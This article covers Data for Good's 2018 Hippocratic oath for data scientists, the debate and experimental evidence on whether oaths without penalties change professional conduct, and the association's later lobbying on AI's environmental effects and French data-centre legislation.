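# Data for Good's Hippocratic Oath for data scientists and its later positions on generative AI

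## What is the oath, what does it ask, and who signed it?

The "Serment d'Hippocrate pour Data Scientist", or Hippocratic oath for data scientists, is a voluntary ethics charter that the French association Data for Good published in 2018. It is named after the ancient Greek oath that many new doctors still swear in a modern form. For the charter's purposes, a data scientist is more or less anyone whose job involves collecting, processing, modelling or analysing data, or making predictions from it. Signatories committed themselves to a set of principles and working practices, but faced no penalty for breaking the oath.

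### Data for Good

Data for Good dates from 2014 and is a non-profit association under the French law of 1901. Volunteers do all of its work. They are data scientists, analysts, engineers, software developers, designers, and product or project managers. Data For Good's *Les grands défis de l'IA générative* (2023), a white paper on AI systems that produce text, images and other content, puts their number at more than 4,000. The French state's open-data portal gives the same figure in data.gouv.fr's *Data for Good* (2023), but this is not independent confirmation, because the association wrote the text and one of its leaders, Benjamin Rouif, administers the page.

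The volunteers work for charities, campaign groups and the "social and solidarity economy", the French term for cooperatives, mutual societies and similar bodies with a social purpose. Every year the association runs "acceleration seasons", in which volunteers support about ten projects. By 2023 it counted more than 100 projects since its foundation, on subjects such as illegal fishing, biodiversity loss and sexism in cinema. The work is open source, so anyone may read, reuse and adapt the code, and a tool that volunteers build for one charity can serve another.

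About two years earlier, Raybaud's *« J'ai quitté le job le plus sexy du XXIe siècle »*, published in *Le Monde* around the end of 2021, described a smaller community of "hundreds" of young data scientists who detected damaged forests in satellite images or mapped river pollution. The association may have grown quickly in between. The two figures may also measure different things, since the 4,000 include other occupations and perhaps people who are registered but not active in any given year.

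The French oath is separate from the ethics code that participants in an American conference with almost the same name, the Data for Good Exchange, were working towards at about the same time. The financial data company Bloomberg ran the conference. Its *Data scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017) describes the meeting of 24 September 2017 at the company's headquarters, where speakers repeatedly raised bias in data and algorithms, and trust between data scientists and the people whose data they hold. Bloomberg announced a joint initiative on these problems with BrightHive and Data for Democracy. A further event on 6 February 2018 produced a draft called "Community Principles for Ethical Data Sharing". According to Eubanks's *a hippocratic oath for data science* (2018), DJ Patil, who had been chief data scientist at the White House science office under President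 Obama, spoke of it as the field's "Constitutional Convention".

### Data ethics in France in 2018

The association wrote its oath in a year when the French state, companies and universities were discussing the ethics of algorithms. The CNIL, the national data protection authority, had opened a public debate on the subject in 2017. A government commission led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, then published a report on artificial intelligence that gave ethics a prominent place. In May 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. It allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

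In March 2018, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook's share price fell. *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* ("Can everyday AI be ethical?"), by Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018), treats the scandal as an example of what happens when the public stops trusting a technology. The paper, written by three mathematicians and a lawyer, also cites two French disputes, one over Linky, the new "smart" electricity meter, and the other over Parcoursup, the new national platform for university admissions.

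Their paper describes what the law still left open. French criminal law punished discrimination against an individual with up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, but the victim had to prove it, and no French legal text defined discrimination against a group. This gap is serious for software because a statistical model can treat one group worse on average while no single member can easily show that it harmed them. Deleting sex or ethnic origin from the data may not prevent this, because shopping habits, location records and opinions on social networks can indirectly carry the same information.

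Legal requirements on explanation and accuracy were also limited. The duty to explain an algorithm's decision applied mainly to public administrations. No law required anyone to publish an algorithm's error rate, although French polling institutes already had to give margins of error. Besse and colleagues pointed out that a 30% error rate matters far more in predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend than in predicting whether a Netflix customer will like a film.

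Many decisions were therefore left to whoever built the system, which led to the idea of an oath. Besse and colleagues trace the idea to Cathy O'Neil, the American mathematician whose book *Weapons of Math Destruction* appeared in French in 2018 and who had spoken of the need for a Hippocratic oath for data scientists. They name Data for Good among the very many groups that took up her suggestion.

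### How volunteers wrote it, and what it asks

*Éthique & numérique* contains the fullest description of the oath's drafting. Two French business associations, Cigref and Syntec Numérique, published this short guide to digital ethics for managers and technical teams in October 2018. Cigref is a network of more than 140 very large companies and public bodies that use digital technology. Syntec Numérique was the trade association of the firms that supply it, with more than 2,000 members. A working group with members from IBM, Renault, Dassault Aviation and Air France-KLM, among others, prepared the guide. It ends with a table of eleven existing initiatives, including the oath.

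According to this entry, a team of Data for Good volunteers proposed the oath, and more than a hundred data scientists and other experts took part in the project. They came from start-ups, large companies, consultancies, small and medium-sized businesses and public administrations, and some were researchers or self-employed. This range matters because civil servants and start-up employees face different pressures at work. It is harder to tell how much it mattered in practice, because the entry doesn't include a breakdown of participants by employer or an account of how the volunteers chose them or settled disagreements. "Took part" could mean months of drafting or a comment on one version. The description also probably came from the association, which was best placed to count the participants.

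Cigref and Syntec Numérique's table gives the oath a longer title than the usual one, presenting it as an oath for data scientists "or for any person working with data". That wording includes people who don't call themselves data scientists, such as a marketing analyst or an official who maintains a database. However, the table lists the intended audience only as "AI professionals".

The charter combines fundamental ethical principles with good practices in the use of data. The principles state values, which a person can agree with without changing how they work, while the practices are things to do or avoid during a project, which a colleague could in theory check. The guide summarises the oath without reprinting its clauses, so a principle-by-principle account is not possible here.

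The guide from Cigref and Syntec Numérique distinguishes ethics from compliance. It defines compliance as obeying an external rule backed by sanctions, and ethics as a person or company working out its own line of conduct, case by case, where values conflict. Ethics "begins where regulation stops", according to the guide, which also cites the Villani report's view that a developer's moral responsibility grows where rules are missing, silent or inadequate. On this view, the oath was never a substitute for the GDPR, which a company had to obey whether or not its staff had signed the oath.

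They also describe how a charter can help someone facing an ethical dilemma at work. They advise stepping back from the daily routine, considering the likely consequences and choosing the best available option. If the interests at stake are too great for those involved to settle the matter fairly, they should turn to a third party, which may be an ethics committee, a contract or a written charter. An employee who objects to a project can then point to a text that is independent of the dispute. The guide's example is a robotics company that forbids a buyer to reprogram its robots in ways that breach its charter of use. Relying on a charter is easier for a company than for an employee, because the company can refuse the customer, whereas the employee has to persuade a manager.

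Raybaud interviewed people who had faced dilemmas of this kind, without linking them to the oath. Florence Drouet, an engineer, chose to develop robot navigation for a medical start-up in order to be useful, then realised that the company was supplying some of its technology to the military. "I had no control over what was done with my skills," said Drouet, who resigned in 2018. Romain Boucher spent three years at a consultancy and left in 2020, having come to object to algorithms for tracking down benefit fraud and to projects involving aerial surveillance. Both objected to the purpose of the work and to who would use it, so careful handling of the data would not have resolved their objections.

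Employers were also discussing good practice at the time, and the guide's checklist gives an idea of what they meant by it. It recommends that companies train designers to recognise bias in training data, test for bias at every stage of development, and be able to explain where the data came from and how the system reached its result. It also recommends that they collect only the personal data they need and send sensitive projects to an ethics committee. These recommendations are for companies, which can pay for training and set up committees. They should not be read into the oath, because an individual signatory controls much less.

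Of the other initiatives in the table, the Holberton-Turing oath was the closest to Data for Good's. Both addressed AI professionals, but Data for Good's had a narrower subject, people's everyday work with data. French and American scientists started the Holberton-Turing oath to unite AI professionals worldwide around respect for human beings and the avoidance of any threat to life. The Montreal Declaration, from the Université de Montréal, set out seven values for a general audience, including well-being, justice and privacy. ADEL was a label for which an organisation submitted its data processing to an audit and received an ethics score.

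### Who signed

Lou Welgryn, Théo Alves Da Costa and Benjamin Rouif wrote in the foreword to Data for Good's white paper, five years after the oath, that "thousands" of AI professionals had signed it. All three were leaders of the association, so the figure is Data for Good's own. They gave no exact total or date for the count, named no signatories, and did not explain how the association checked that signatories worked with data.

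The signatories, the hundred or so people who took part in the drafting, and the 4,000 volunteers described in the white paper are three different groups. Some people surely belong to all three, so adding the numbers would count them more than once, and the size of the overlap is unknown. The size of the association is also not evidence for the number of signatures.

Cigref and Syntec Numérique put employment in the French digital sector at 447,000 in 2018, so five thousand signatures would equal about 1% of that. The comparison is rough, since most of those employees were not data scientists, and many data scientists worked outside the sector, for banks, hospitals or ministries. Calculating a proper rate of uptake would require a count of people in France who work with data, and under the oath's longer title that number could be very large.

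The white paper also gives no information about the signatories' employers. Without a breakdown by company, the number of signatures doesn't show whether the oath spread through whole data teams, whose members could support one another in refusing a task, or reached scattered individuals.

### How others received it

By October 2018, the employers' guide already included an entry on the oath, and Besse and colleagues had mentioned Data for Good in their conclusion. The guide was more valuable for publicity, because Syntec Numérique's member firms accounted for 80% of their sector's turnover and Cigref's members were among the largest employers in the country. The entry describes the oath, but Cigref and Syntec Numérique did not urge their members to sign it or write it into company charters.

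The mathematicians and the lawyer counted such texts as "soft law", meaning rules without legal force, that could help to define fair and transparent algorithms while the new legislation was becoming established. They noted that statisticians in Europe and America had long had their own codes of practice, but warned against applying those to the new field without thought, since informed consent, for instance, is a different matter when a website collects it. They also thought the public could hardly trust technology vendors without checks, and proposed an independent label that a company would earn by passing an audit. They doubted self-regulation in general and did not criticize Data for Good's text in particular.

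AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, included the oath in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue of 167 texts. The entry lists the oath under French civil society as a "voluntary commitment" and gives no year. It is the only one of the eight French entries in that class. Six are recommendations, including the CNIL's report and two separate entries for the Villani report, and ADEL is listed as a "binding agreement". The catalogue cannot show whether anyone kept the oath. AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020 and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024, leaving it online as an archive.

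The *Le Monde* article is the best evidence of how the association's ethical work looked to an outsider, although it does not mention the oath by name. Raybaud reported that the volunteers wanted to help charities and spread an ethical outlook through their profession. Alves Da Costa, then 29 and one of the community's organisers, had thought of giving up the work but decided that working with companies would have the most effect, and was running AI projects meant to speed up clients' ecological transition. Elian Masnada, who taught data science at the engineering school CY Tech, took the similar view that a tool is never bad in itself and that it is better to have people with a strong conscience in the field. Students at the school took humanities courses throughout their training to make them aware of ethical questions, though the article does not connect those courses with the oath.

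Boucher disagreed with all of this. Boucher told the newspaper that making a company's data work greener was an illusion, because the technique itself and what it depends on remain a problem, starting with data centres that consume enormous amounts of energy. Boucher was criticising the kind of career that Alves Da Costa had chosen, but the objection also applies to any charter for people who stay in the profession, since a signatory may follow every good practice on a project that, in Boucher's view, nobody should be doing.

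## Can an oath without penalties change what data scientists do?

### What stands behind a doctor's oath

In the 2012 version of the French doctors' oath, new doctors promise to keep patients' secrets, never to betray their trust and not to let a thirst for gain influence them (reprinted in Barsuglia, Bérard and colleagues, 2026, *Du serment doctoral d'intégrité scientifique à un serment personnel*).

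Institutions back these promises. Enssib's *Serment doctoral d'intégrité scientifique* (2022), a dossier hosted by France's national library school, explains that the oath marks entry into a single profession with its own governing body, the Order, and a disciplinary court. The court judges breaches of the profession's rules and can at most strike a doctor off the Order's register. The exact words of the oath matter less. About a third of American medical schools use a version that Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964, according to *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021). Many schools require no oath at all, as an essay on the technology site HackerNoon points out, but their graduates still need a licence.

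Data scientists have no licence, register or disciplinary court, so companies can employ anyone, including someone who has broken every clause of Data for Good's charter. They also often work at a distance from the people they affect. A doctor usually treats someone in the same room, who can ask questions and complain, whereas a data scientist may build a model that scores thousands of strangers. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental researcher, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI practitioners "may never meet those most impacted by their work", but still thought oaths were a step in the right direction.

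Some writers want to give AI workers the institutions that doctors have. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) calls for national organisations that keep registers of AI developers, as medical societies do for doctors. The American law professor Chinmayi Sharma goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), proposing that engineers must hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. They would have standard training and binding technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose or predict COVID-19. One review of 62 diagnostic and prognostic models found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using some such tools. Sharma argues that the basic errors behind these tools would count as malpractice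 in a licensed profession.

Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that AI engineers are ready for a professional standard of care, because the field is young and has not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that this is the reason to create a profession, which would force the field to agree on them. Choi's doubt is still serious for the near future, because a disciplinary court needs rules to apply.

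Other oaths from 2018 had no means of enforcement either. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published one in a report on undergraduate teaching, next to a modern version of the doctors' oath. Their *Data Science Oath* (2018) was meant to provoke discussion of the field's future norms, and the report's committee called both oaths "necessary but not sufficient". The *Data Science Oath* was for people learning to work with data, so it is closer in subject to Data for Good's oath than the broader Holberton-Turing oath is.

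### An invented example: the hiring model

Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to choose applicants for interview. A data scientist there who has signed the oath tests the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The model shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%). A woman's chance is three-fifths of a man's, and at the men's rate another 120 women would have been shortlisted. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this gap among 2,000 applicants, although it could easily explain the same percentages in a test of 50 men and 50 women, where the model would have shortlisted 15 men and 9 women.

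The gap alone doesn't prove that the model is unfair, because the two groups might differ in experience or qualifications. The data scientist compares men and women with similar CVs, finds that most of the gap remains, and reports it. The manager has a deadline and releases the model anyway.

Up to this point, the oath may have helped by giving the data scientist a reason to run a test that nobody had requested and a text to point to when objecting. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) cites earlier work that lists having a reason to decline unethical tasks among the benefits of a code of ethics.

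But the manager hasn't signed anything, and the oath doesn't protect the data scientist from a bad appraisal or dismissal. The 820 rejected women don't learn from it that anything went wrong, either. McNamara and colleagues mention a similar real case. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that cut pollution only when it detected an official emissions test. Software engineers raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities. The scandal had cost the company $30 billion by 2017, and by one estimate the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone.

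An employer's own rules could have changed the outcome in the hiring case. They could require someone outside the project to approve any model with a gap above a certain size, and forbid reprisals against the person who reports the gap. The law can bind employers that would never adopt such rules. It can require a company to test its models, let a regulator demand the results and impose fines, and protect an employee who goes to that regulator. A rejected applicant would probably never see the two percentages, and so would find it hard to meet the burden of proof that French criminal law placed on victims in 2018.

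### Objections to oaths

Kate Mannell, Robbie Fordyce and Suneel Jethani, media researchers in Australia, argued in *Cultural Studies* in 2022 that the comparison with medicine fails. They think an oath offers an individual answer to systemic problems. The companies that profit from extracting data would keep doing so, while responsibility shifted to their employees. They add that "do no harm" is hard to swear meaningfully in data science, where people often disagree about what counts as harm and companies have been slow to acknowledge it. Because so many different people handle data, it is also unclear who belongs to the profession and who could punish a breach.

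The usual reply is that employees face these choices whether or not anyone reforms the system. In *Why does the world need an AI Oath?* (2026), Lyndon Drake, a chaplain and researcher who is helping to write an AI oath at Oxford, accepts that most people in AI have "limited agency", but says they still have to make moral decisions about their daily work. This answers part of the objection, but the data scientist in the hiring example made a good decision and the model still went into use. Mannell and colleagues accept that proposals for oaths can help change the technology industry's culture, provided that other regulation comes too.

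The worry about punishing workers instead of companies applies more to Sharma's licences than to Data for Good's charter, which has no penalties. Adding penalties would give an oath more force, but it would put the risk on employees, who often have the least power to change a product.

Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, raised a different problem, about who writes these texts. She was responding to the American "Community Principles", whose drafters came mainly from industry and academia. She agreed that practitioners should lead work on a professional code, but wanted them to hear from the people whom the most invasive and punitive systems target. Families interviewed for her book had described digital tools that worsened bias and violated their basic rights. She also wrote an alternative, the "Oath of Digital Non-Harm", which includes promises not to collect data for its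 own sake and not to design any system that overturns an established legal right of the poor.

The American draft shows why this might matter. One of its principles was to remove data on race, gender, disability and religion where possible, to reduce bias. In the hiring example, a data scientist who deleted every record of applicants' sex could no longer calculate the two shortlisting rates. A rejected applicant would have had good reason to ask how anyone was going to check for bias. The best reply to Eubanks is to invite people whom algorithms have judged to the next round of drafting. The published description of who worked on Data for Good's oath mentions no one who took part for that reason.

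The bluntest objection, from the HackerNoon essay, is that codes are "just words" unless someone can punish those who ignore them. According to the essay, probably no data science community is cohesive enough to enforce rules even on its own members, and many notorious failures came from poor design rather than bad intentions. If the data scientist in the hiring example had never thought to compare men with women, a sincere promise to be fair would have made no difference. Yet the essay also describes codes as a way for members of a community to commit publicly to its ideals. On this view, an oath can help build the shared identity that data scientists lack, and enforcement might follow later. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on signatories knowing and supporting one another, which a list of names on a website doesn't ensure.

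A more practical reply is to pair the oath with a checklist. In *Of Oaths and Checklists*, a 2018 chapter of a book on data ethics, Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil were sceptical of oaths because people take them once and then have no reason to keep them in mind, and because their principles are very general. A checklist can deal with both problems. For the hiring model, an item might read "compare shortlisting rates for men and women before each release", and the team would see it at every release.

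### What experiments have found

McNamara and colleagues tested how a code of ethics affects software developers. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer and responded to 11 short ethical dilemmas, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

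The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. In one dilemma, participants could download company data to a personal drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. In both groups of professionals, 84% made the safer choice and stayed late (41 of the 49 who had seen the code and 47 of the 56 who had not).

This is discouraging for charters, since the participants had the code in front of them and a Data for Good signatory may have read the oath years earlier. But the study measured what people said they would do, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The comparison group had also read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general reminder. And the participants made no promise, whereas people who sign an oath choose to commit themselves.

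Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and its results may be useful to anyone designing training. None of the 19 students who recognised the case would have built the cheating software, while students who didn't mention the scandal were more willing to. Knowing the story may have changed the 19 students' minds, or students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

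Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested honesty oaths in a much larger experiment, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Participants earned small sums by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their own income and paid a 35% "tax" on it, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned £1 kept 65p if they reported it honestly and the whole pound if they reported nothing. Participants took one of 21 oaths or, in the control group, none.

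The preprint *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024) gives the detailed results. People reported an average of 82.3% of their income without an oath and 86.2% with one, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect. The most successful was a promise to be honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", which raised the share of income reported by an estimated 8.5 points and cut the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Oaths that appealed to honour, trust, empathy or good character had no credible effect. After correction for multiple comparisons, however, none of the special wordings was significantly better than a plain promise to give honest information, so the evidence for specific wording is only suggestive.

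The timing of the oath made a small difference. People who swore just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, while those who swore minutes earlier, before the sorting task, declared 85.0%. Zickfeld and colleagues say it is still unclear how long the effect lasts. This is the most important open question for a charter that someone signs once online and may not see again.

The tax game also differs from data work because each player knew the true figure and could report it without anyone's permission. Fairness in a hiring model takes judgement, and the final decision often belongs to somebody else. The result applies best to narrow acts of honesty, such as reporting a model's error rate or the gap between men and women. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, suggests in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) that oaths may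 be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify, and advises companies to avoid general pledges. A smaller experiment, *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, also suggests that the effect is narrow, since online workers who took an oath to tell the truth told far fewer of the biggest lies but shirked about as much as the others.

Dutch banks provide evidence from a real workplace, though their oath carries penalties. From 2015 some 90,000 bankers had to swear to uphold a set of standards or risk blacklisting, fines or suspension (Associations Now, *An Oath to Serve*, 2014). Loonen and Rutgers noted that the government had no empirical study to support the measure (*Swearing to be a Good Banker*, 2016). Weitzel and Kirchler later sent professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 financial advisers, who each had to choose between the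 customer's interest and the bank's (*The Banker's oath and financial advice*, 2023). With no reminder of the oath, nearly half of the advice was not in the customer's interest, according to a 2021 presentation of the same research (*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*). Advisers put the bank first less often when the customer mentioned the oath directly. Indirect reminders had no clear effect, and the oath did less than Dutch regulators had expected.

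All of these advisers worked under the oath, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without it. It does show that advisers can still give a great deal of bad advice under an oath with penalties, and that a reminder at the right moment helps. Data for Good's signatories face no penalties, and in most jobs they have no customer who knows about the oath.

### An oath in French law

France has since made an oath compulsory for every new holder of a doctorate, including those in data science. The Senate adopted the idea in October 2020 as an amendment to a research funding law, and a ministerial order of August 2022 set the terms. After a successful thesis defence, the new doctor promises, as far as it depends on them, to treat knowledge, methods and results honestly throughout their career, whatever sector they work in. More than 10,000 people take the oath each year, according to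 *An oath during all PhD's defences in France*.

The law requires the oath but creates no professional body to enforce it. Enssib's dossier therefore calls the common comparison with the Hippocratic oath inexact. People with doctorates enter many occupations and answer to whichever courts or disciplinary bodies cover their work. The doctoral oath is also narrower than Data for Good's, because it covers scientific integrity but not how research is used. The data scientist in the hiring example could keep it by reporting the two percentages accurately, whatever the manager then did.

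Making an oath compulsory ensures that people take it but may weaken their commitment to it. Zickfeld and colleagues let their participants decline to swear because earlier research had found that oaths work better when people take them freely. In 2000, participants at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered sixteen proposed oaths for scientists. Most saw some educational value in the idea but opposed an official text.

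Barsuglia and colleagues, five French researchers, have tried to make the doctoral oath more personal through a workshop. They tested a three-hour version in September 2024 and ran a full-day version in doctoral schools in Paris and Lyon in 2025. Participants read the official oath alongside others, including one by the philosopher Michel Serres in which scientists swear not to let their knowledge serve violence, ignorance or inequality. They debate whether scientists are responsible for how their results are used. Each participant then writes ten sentences about what they value in research or what constrains them, and spends half an hour writing their own oath, which they may read to the group. Students can add this oath at the thesis defence, but it cannot replace the official one.

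The workshop requires much more of people than signing a web page does. Its questions about constraints come close to the problem in the hiring example, where the data scientist knew what was right but lacked the power to do it. Barsuglia and colleagues describe the method but don't measure whether it changes anyone's conduct. They suggest collecting the personal oaths in a "bank" for sociologists to study, which could at least show whether young scientists promise different things when they choose the words themselves.

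## Why did Data for Good turn to political campaigning on AI?

By 2025, two years after it published its white paper on generative AI, Data for Good was lobbying members of parliament. Lou Welgryn, then its president, explained why in a French interview on the environmental podcast Planet is the Limit. She said the association wanted to do more than build tools because technology companies were pushing AI on every part of society. As an example of their attitude, she cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In her paraphrase, Schmidt wanted to abandon climate targets, deregulate AI and let it find the solution. Data for Good was therefore lobbying more and more against deregulation, and speaking in public about AI's environmental and social effects.

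The episode is undated, but Welgryn probably spoke around the middle of 2025. She says parliament is voting "now" on a bill that the National Assembly adopted at first reading on 17 June 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique*, 2025). She also recommends *Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, as a book that has just come out.

Her own career may be part of the explanation. As a student she was vice-president of a small party that ran 100 candidates under 25 in the 2017 parliamentary elections. She drafted its environmental programme, felt she knew too little for the job, and went on to work at Carbone 4, a carbon accounting consultancy. She helped run Data for Good in her spare time for seven years, and that January she began working for it full-time. Lobbying takes time that volunteers with other jobs seldom have. The association had also grown,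 by her count, to more than 7,000 volunteers and 130 projects.

### The argument, step by step

The podcast's host asked what habits people should adopt. Welgryn replied that the association doesn't particularly give advice of that kind and asks for "strong political choices" instead. (She did later suggest keeping devices for longer and moving to open-source software.)

She starts from a definition by Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI* and describes AI as the product of extracting resources, data and labour. Companies need metals, water and electricity for chips and data centres. They train their models on material taken from the public web, and they pay people very little to sort and moderate it. Measuring only electricity use therefore leaves out much of AI's impact.

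Welgryn argues that greater efficiency won't solve the resource problem because of the rebound effect, in which people respond to a more efficient technology by using more of it. If each request to a chatbot takes half as much electricity but people send three times as many, total consumption rises by half. She points out that chips and data centres keep getting more efficient while the industry keeps building more and larger ones. This shows that growth is outpacing efficiency, but not how much of that growth efficiency caused, since demand for AI might have risen quickly anyway.

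Even a clean and efficient data centre can do harm through what its AI is used for, such as helping an oil company find more oil. Welgryn adds that social networks' recommendation algorithms spread climate disinformation because extreme content holds people's attention, and that this slows support for environmental policy. She admits that such indirect effects are very hard to quantify.

She also rejects the idea that technology is neutral. She says the choice of data and the way engineers design a model build a particular view of the world into it, and that people have to understand that view to fight it. The teacher Elian Masnada takes nearly the opposite position, that a tool is never bad in itself.

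Welgryn concludes that society should decide collectively which needs require AI, then plan enough infrastructure to meet them. At present, she says, companies build first and the market decides. Her premises give good reasons for wanting a public decision, but she doesn't explain who would make it, beyond asking for civil society to be included. The decision would also be difficult to carry out, because the same data centre can run a hospital's software and an advertising system, so approving the building doesn't settle which of them it will serve.

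### Checking two of the figures

Welgryn, citing the International Energy Agency, said that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and would reach about 3% by 2030. Her first figure matches the agency's 2025 report, which *Le coût environnemental de l'intelligence artificielle* (Obono, 2026) cites as giving 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2024. Her 2030 figure is also about right. The agency's newer outlook, from November 2026, projects 1,000 TWh by 2030, as reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). That would be 3.6% of the world's 2024 consumption, and a smaller share of 2030's if total demand grows.

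However, both numbers cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. AI accounted for only about a tenth of the 2024 total, according to Obono, or roughly 0.15% of the world's electricity. The worry is about growth, and the agency expects AI facilities to cause about three-quarters of the increase in data centres' electricity use to 2030. Data centres also put more pressure on the electricity supply in some places than global averages suggest. Welgryn gave the example of Ireland, where she said they used 21% of the electricity.

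Her most striking figure is less well supported. She said that a single contract with Microsoft allows ExxonMobil to extract an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day thanks to AI. When the companies announced the partnership in February 2019, this was a forecast that Microsoft's technology might add up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an American oil field, counting gas as its equivalent in oil. The technology included cloud computing and sensors as well as machine learning. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft was selling its services as a way to produce more oil, but it doesn't show how much extra oil was produced.

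### The simplification bill

The bill that Welgryn mentioned was a government measure to "simplify economic life". Article 15 would let the government declare a data centre a "project of major national interest", a status that speeds up connection to the electricity grid and changes to local planning documents. Welgryn objected that it would exempt data centres from many environmental rules and exclude residents from decisions about their own area.

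Other groups were already fighting the article. In March 2025, the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net and its partners in the Hiatus coalition asked parliament to delete the article and impose a two-year moratorium (La Quadrature du Net, *« Simplification » Bill*, 2025). Bouloux worked with the same association and then proposed the deletion in the National Assembly in *Amendement n° 1361* (2025), but withdrew the amendment before debate.

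Welgryn, giving the associations' side, described an unequal contest between four associations, which talked to deputies when their other work left them time, and the trade association France Datacenter. She said France Datacenter's members included Amazon, Google and the oil and gas giants.

Parliament gave the bill its final approval in April 2026. On 21 May the Constitutional Council struck down 25 articles of the law, a decision that Guimbretiere (2026) welcomed on behalf of the CFDT trade union in *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l'exigence de dialogue démocratique*. The data-centre provision survived as Article 35 of the law of 26 May 2026.

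Opponents of the article therefore lost on the main point, but the law does limit the industry's gains. A data centre can't use its new status to claim an "overriding reason of major public interest", according to the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Loi n°2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie économique*. Developers need such a reason before they may harm protected species. Authorities may also refuse a building permit where water is scarce.

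In *Centres de données (data centers)*, the environmental lawyer Gossement (2026) adds that the law creates an extra charge for drawing unlimited power from the transmission grid, and doubts that the reform will simplify much. But the law also puts the prefect, the state's local representative, in charge of processing the building permit, which supports Welgryn's complaint about local control. It is unclear whether Data for Good's lobbying influenced any of these terms.

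### The case for building data centres in France

Ministers defend the policy mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Kloetzli's *Data centers en France* (2026) reports that Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, has argued that nobody can stop AI and that it must be mastered. According to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026), France has more than 350 data centres, which the government considers too few to secure the country's digital sovereignty. *Les data centers* (2025), from the think tank Choiseul, likewise calls them pillars of French and European sovereignty, on which businesses and public services depend.

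Critics usually respond by asking who will own the data centres. Kloetzli, who writes for the environmental site Bon Pote and is plainly hostile to the policy, cites a parliamentary inquiry that found non-European companies account for more than 90% of the power reserved for French projects. Welgryn made the same point about the 35 sites President Macron announced around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, arguing that American-run data centres would deepen France's dependence.

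This weakens the argument from sovereignty more than the argument from investment, because foreign money is part of what the government wanted. Macron had announced €109 billion of foreign and other investment in AI. In February 2026 the Senate's economic affairs committee rejected a separate bill to regulate where companies build data centres. It said existing rules already dealt with most of the problems and parliament should pass Article 15 instead (Sénat, 2026). Welgryn responded by questioning the state's priorities, since it was cutting the ecology ministry's budget at the same time.

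France's low-carbon electricity is probably the best climate argument for the policy. Obono notes that making the equipment causes about a quarter of the digital sector's carbon footprint worldwide but half of it in France, because running the machines there emits so little. If a company is going to build a data centre somewhere, emissions will be lower if it chooses France over a country that burns coal.

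The argument weakens if easier permits lead to data centres that nobody would otherwise have built, or if the new data centres take clean power from other uses. In Marseille, data centres in the port delayed the supply of electricity for charging city buses and for powering docked ships, which burn fuel without it. Welgryn used the port as an example. Obono, a deputy for the left-wing party La France insoumise and also a critic of the industry, says the grid operator itself has acknowledged the conflict.

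AI might also cut emissions elsewhere. According to Begeek's *L'essor des data centers pour l'IA relance le débat sur l'énergie* (2026), Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner, thinks AI can do so under proper rules, and that AI data centres emit only a fraction of what the world's open landfills do. Obono accepts that environmentally useful applications exist but considers them a minority. On Welgryn's argument, this is a reason to choose the useful applications and build for those. Her opponents could reply that nobody knows in advance which applications will be useful.

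### The "Data Center Bombs" map

On 3 December 2026 Data for Good launched an online map of Europe's data centres with Hubblo, an environmental consultancy, and Investigate Europe, a group of journalists. Companies had lobbied successfully for European rules that keep the figures for individual sites confidential, so the partners estimated these figures from planning documents, operators' declarations, commercial sources and satellite images, which Data for Good and Hubblo analysed.

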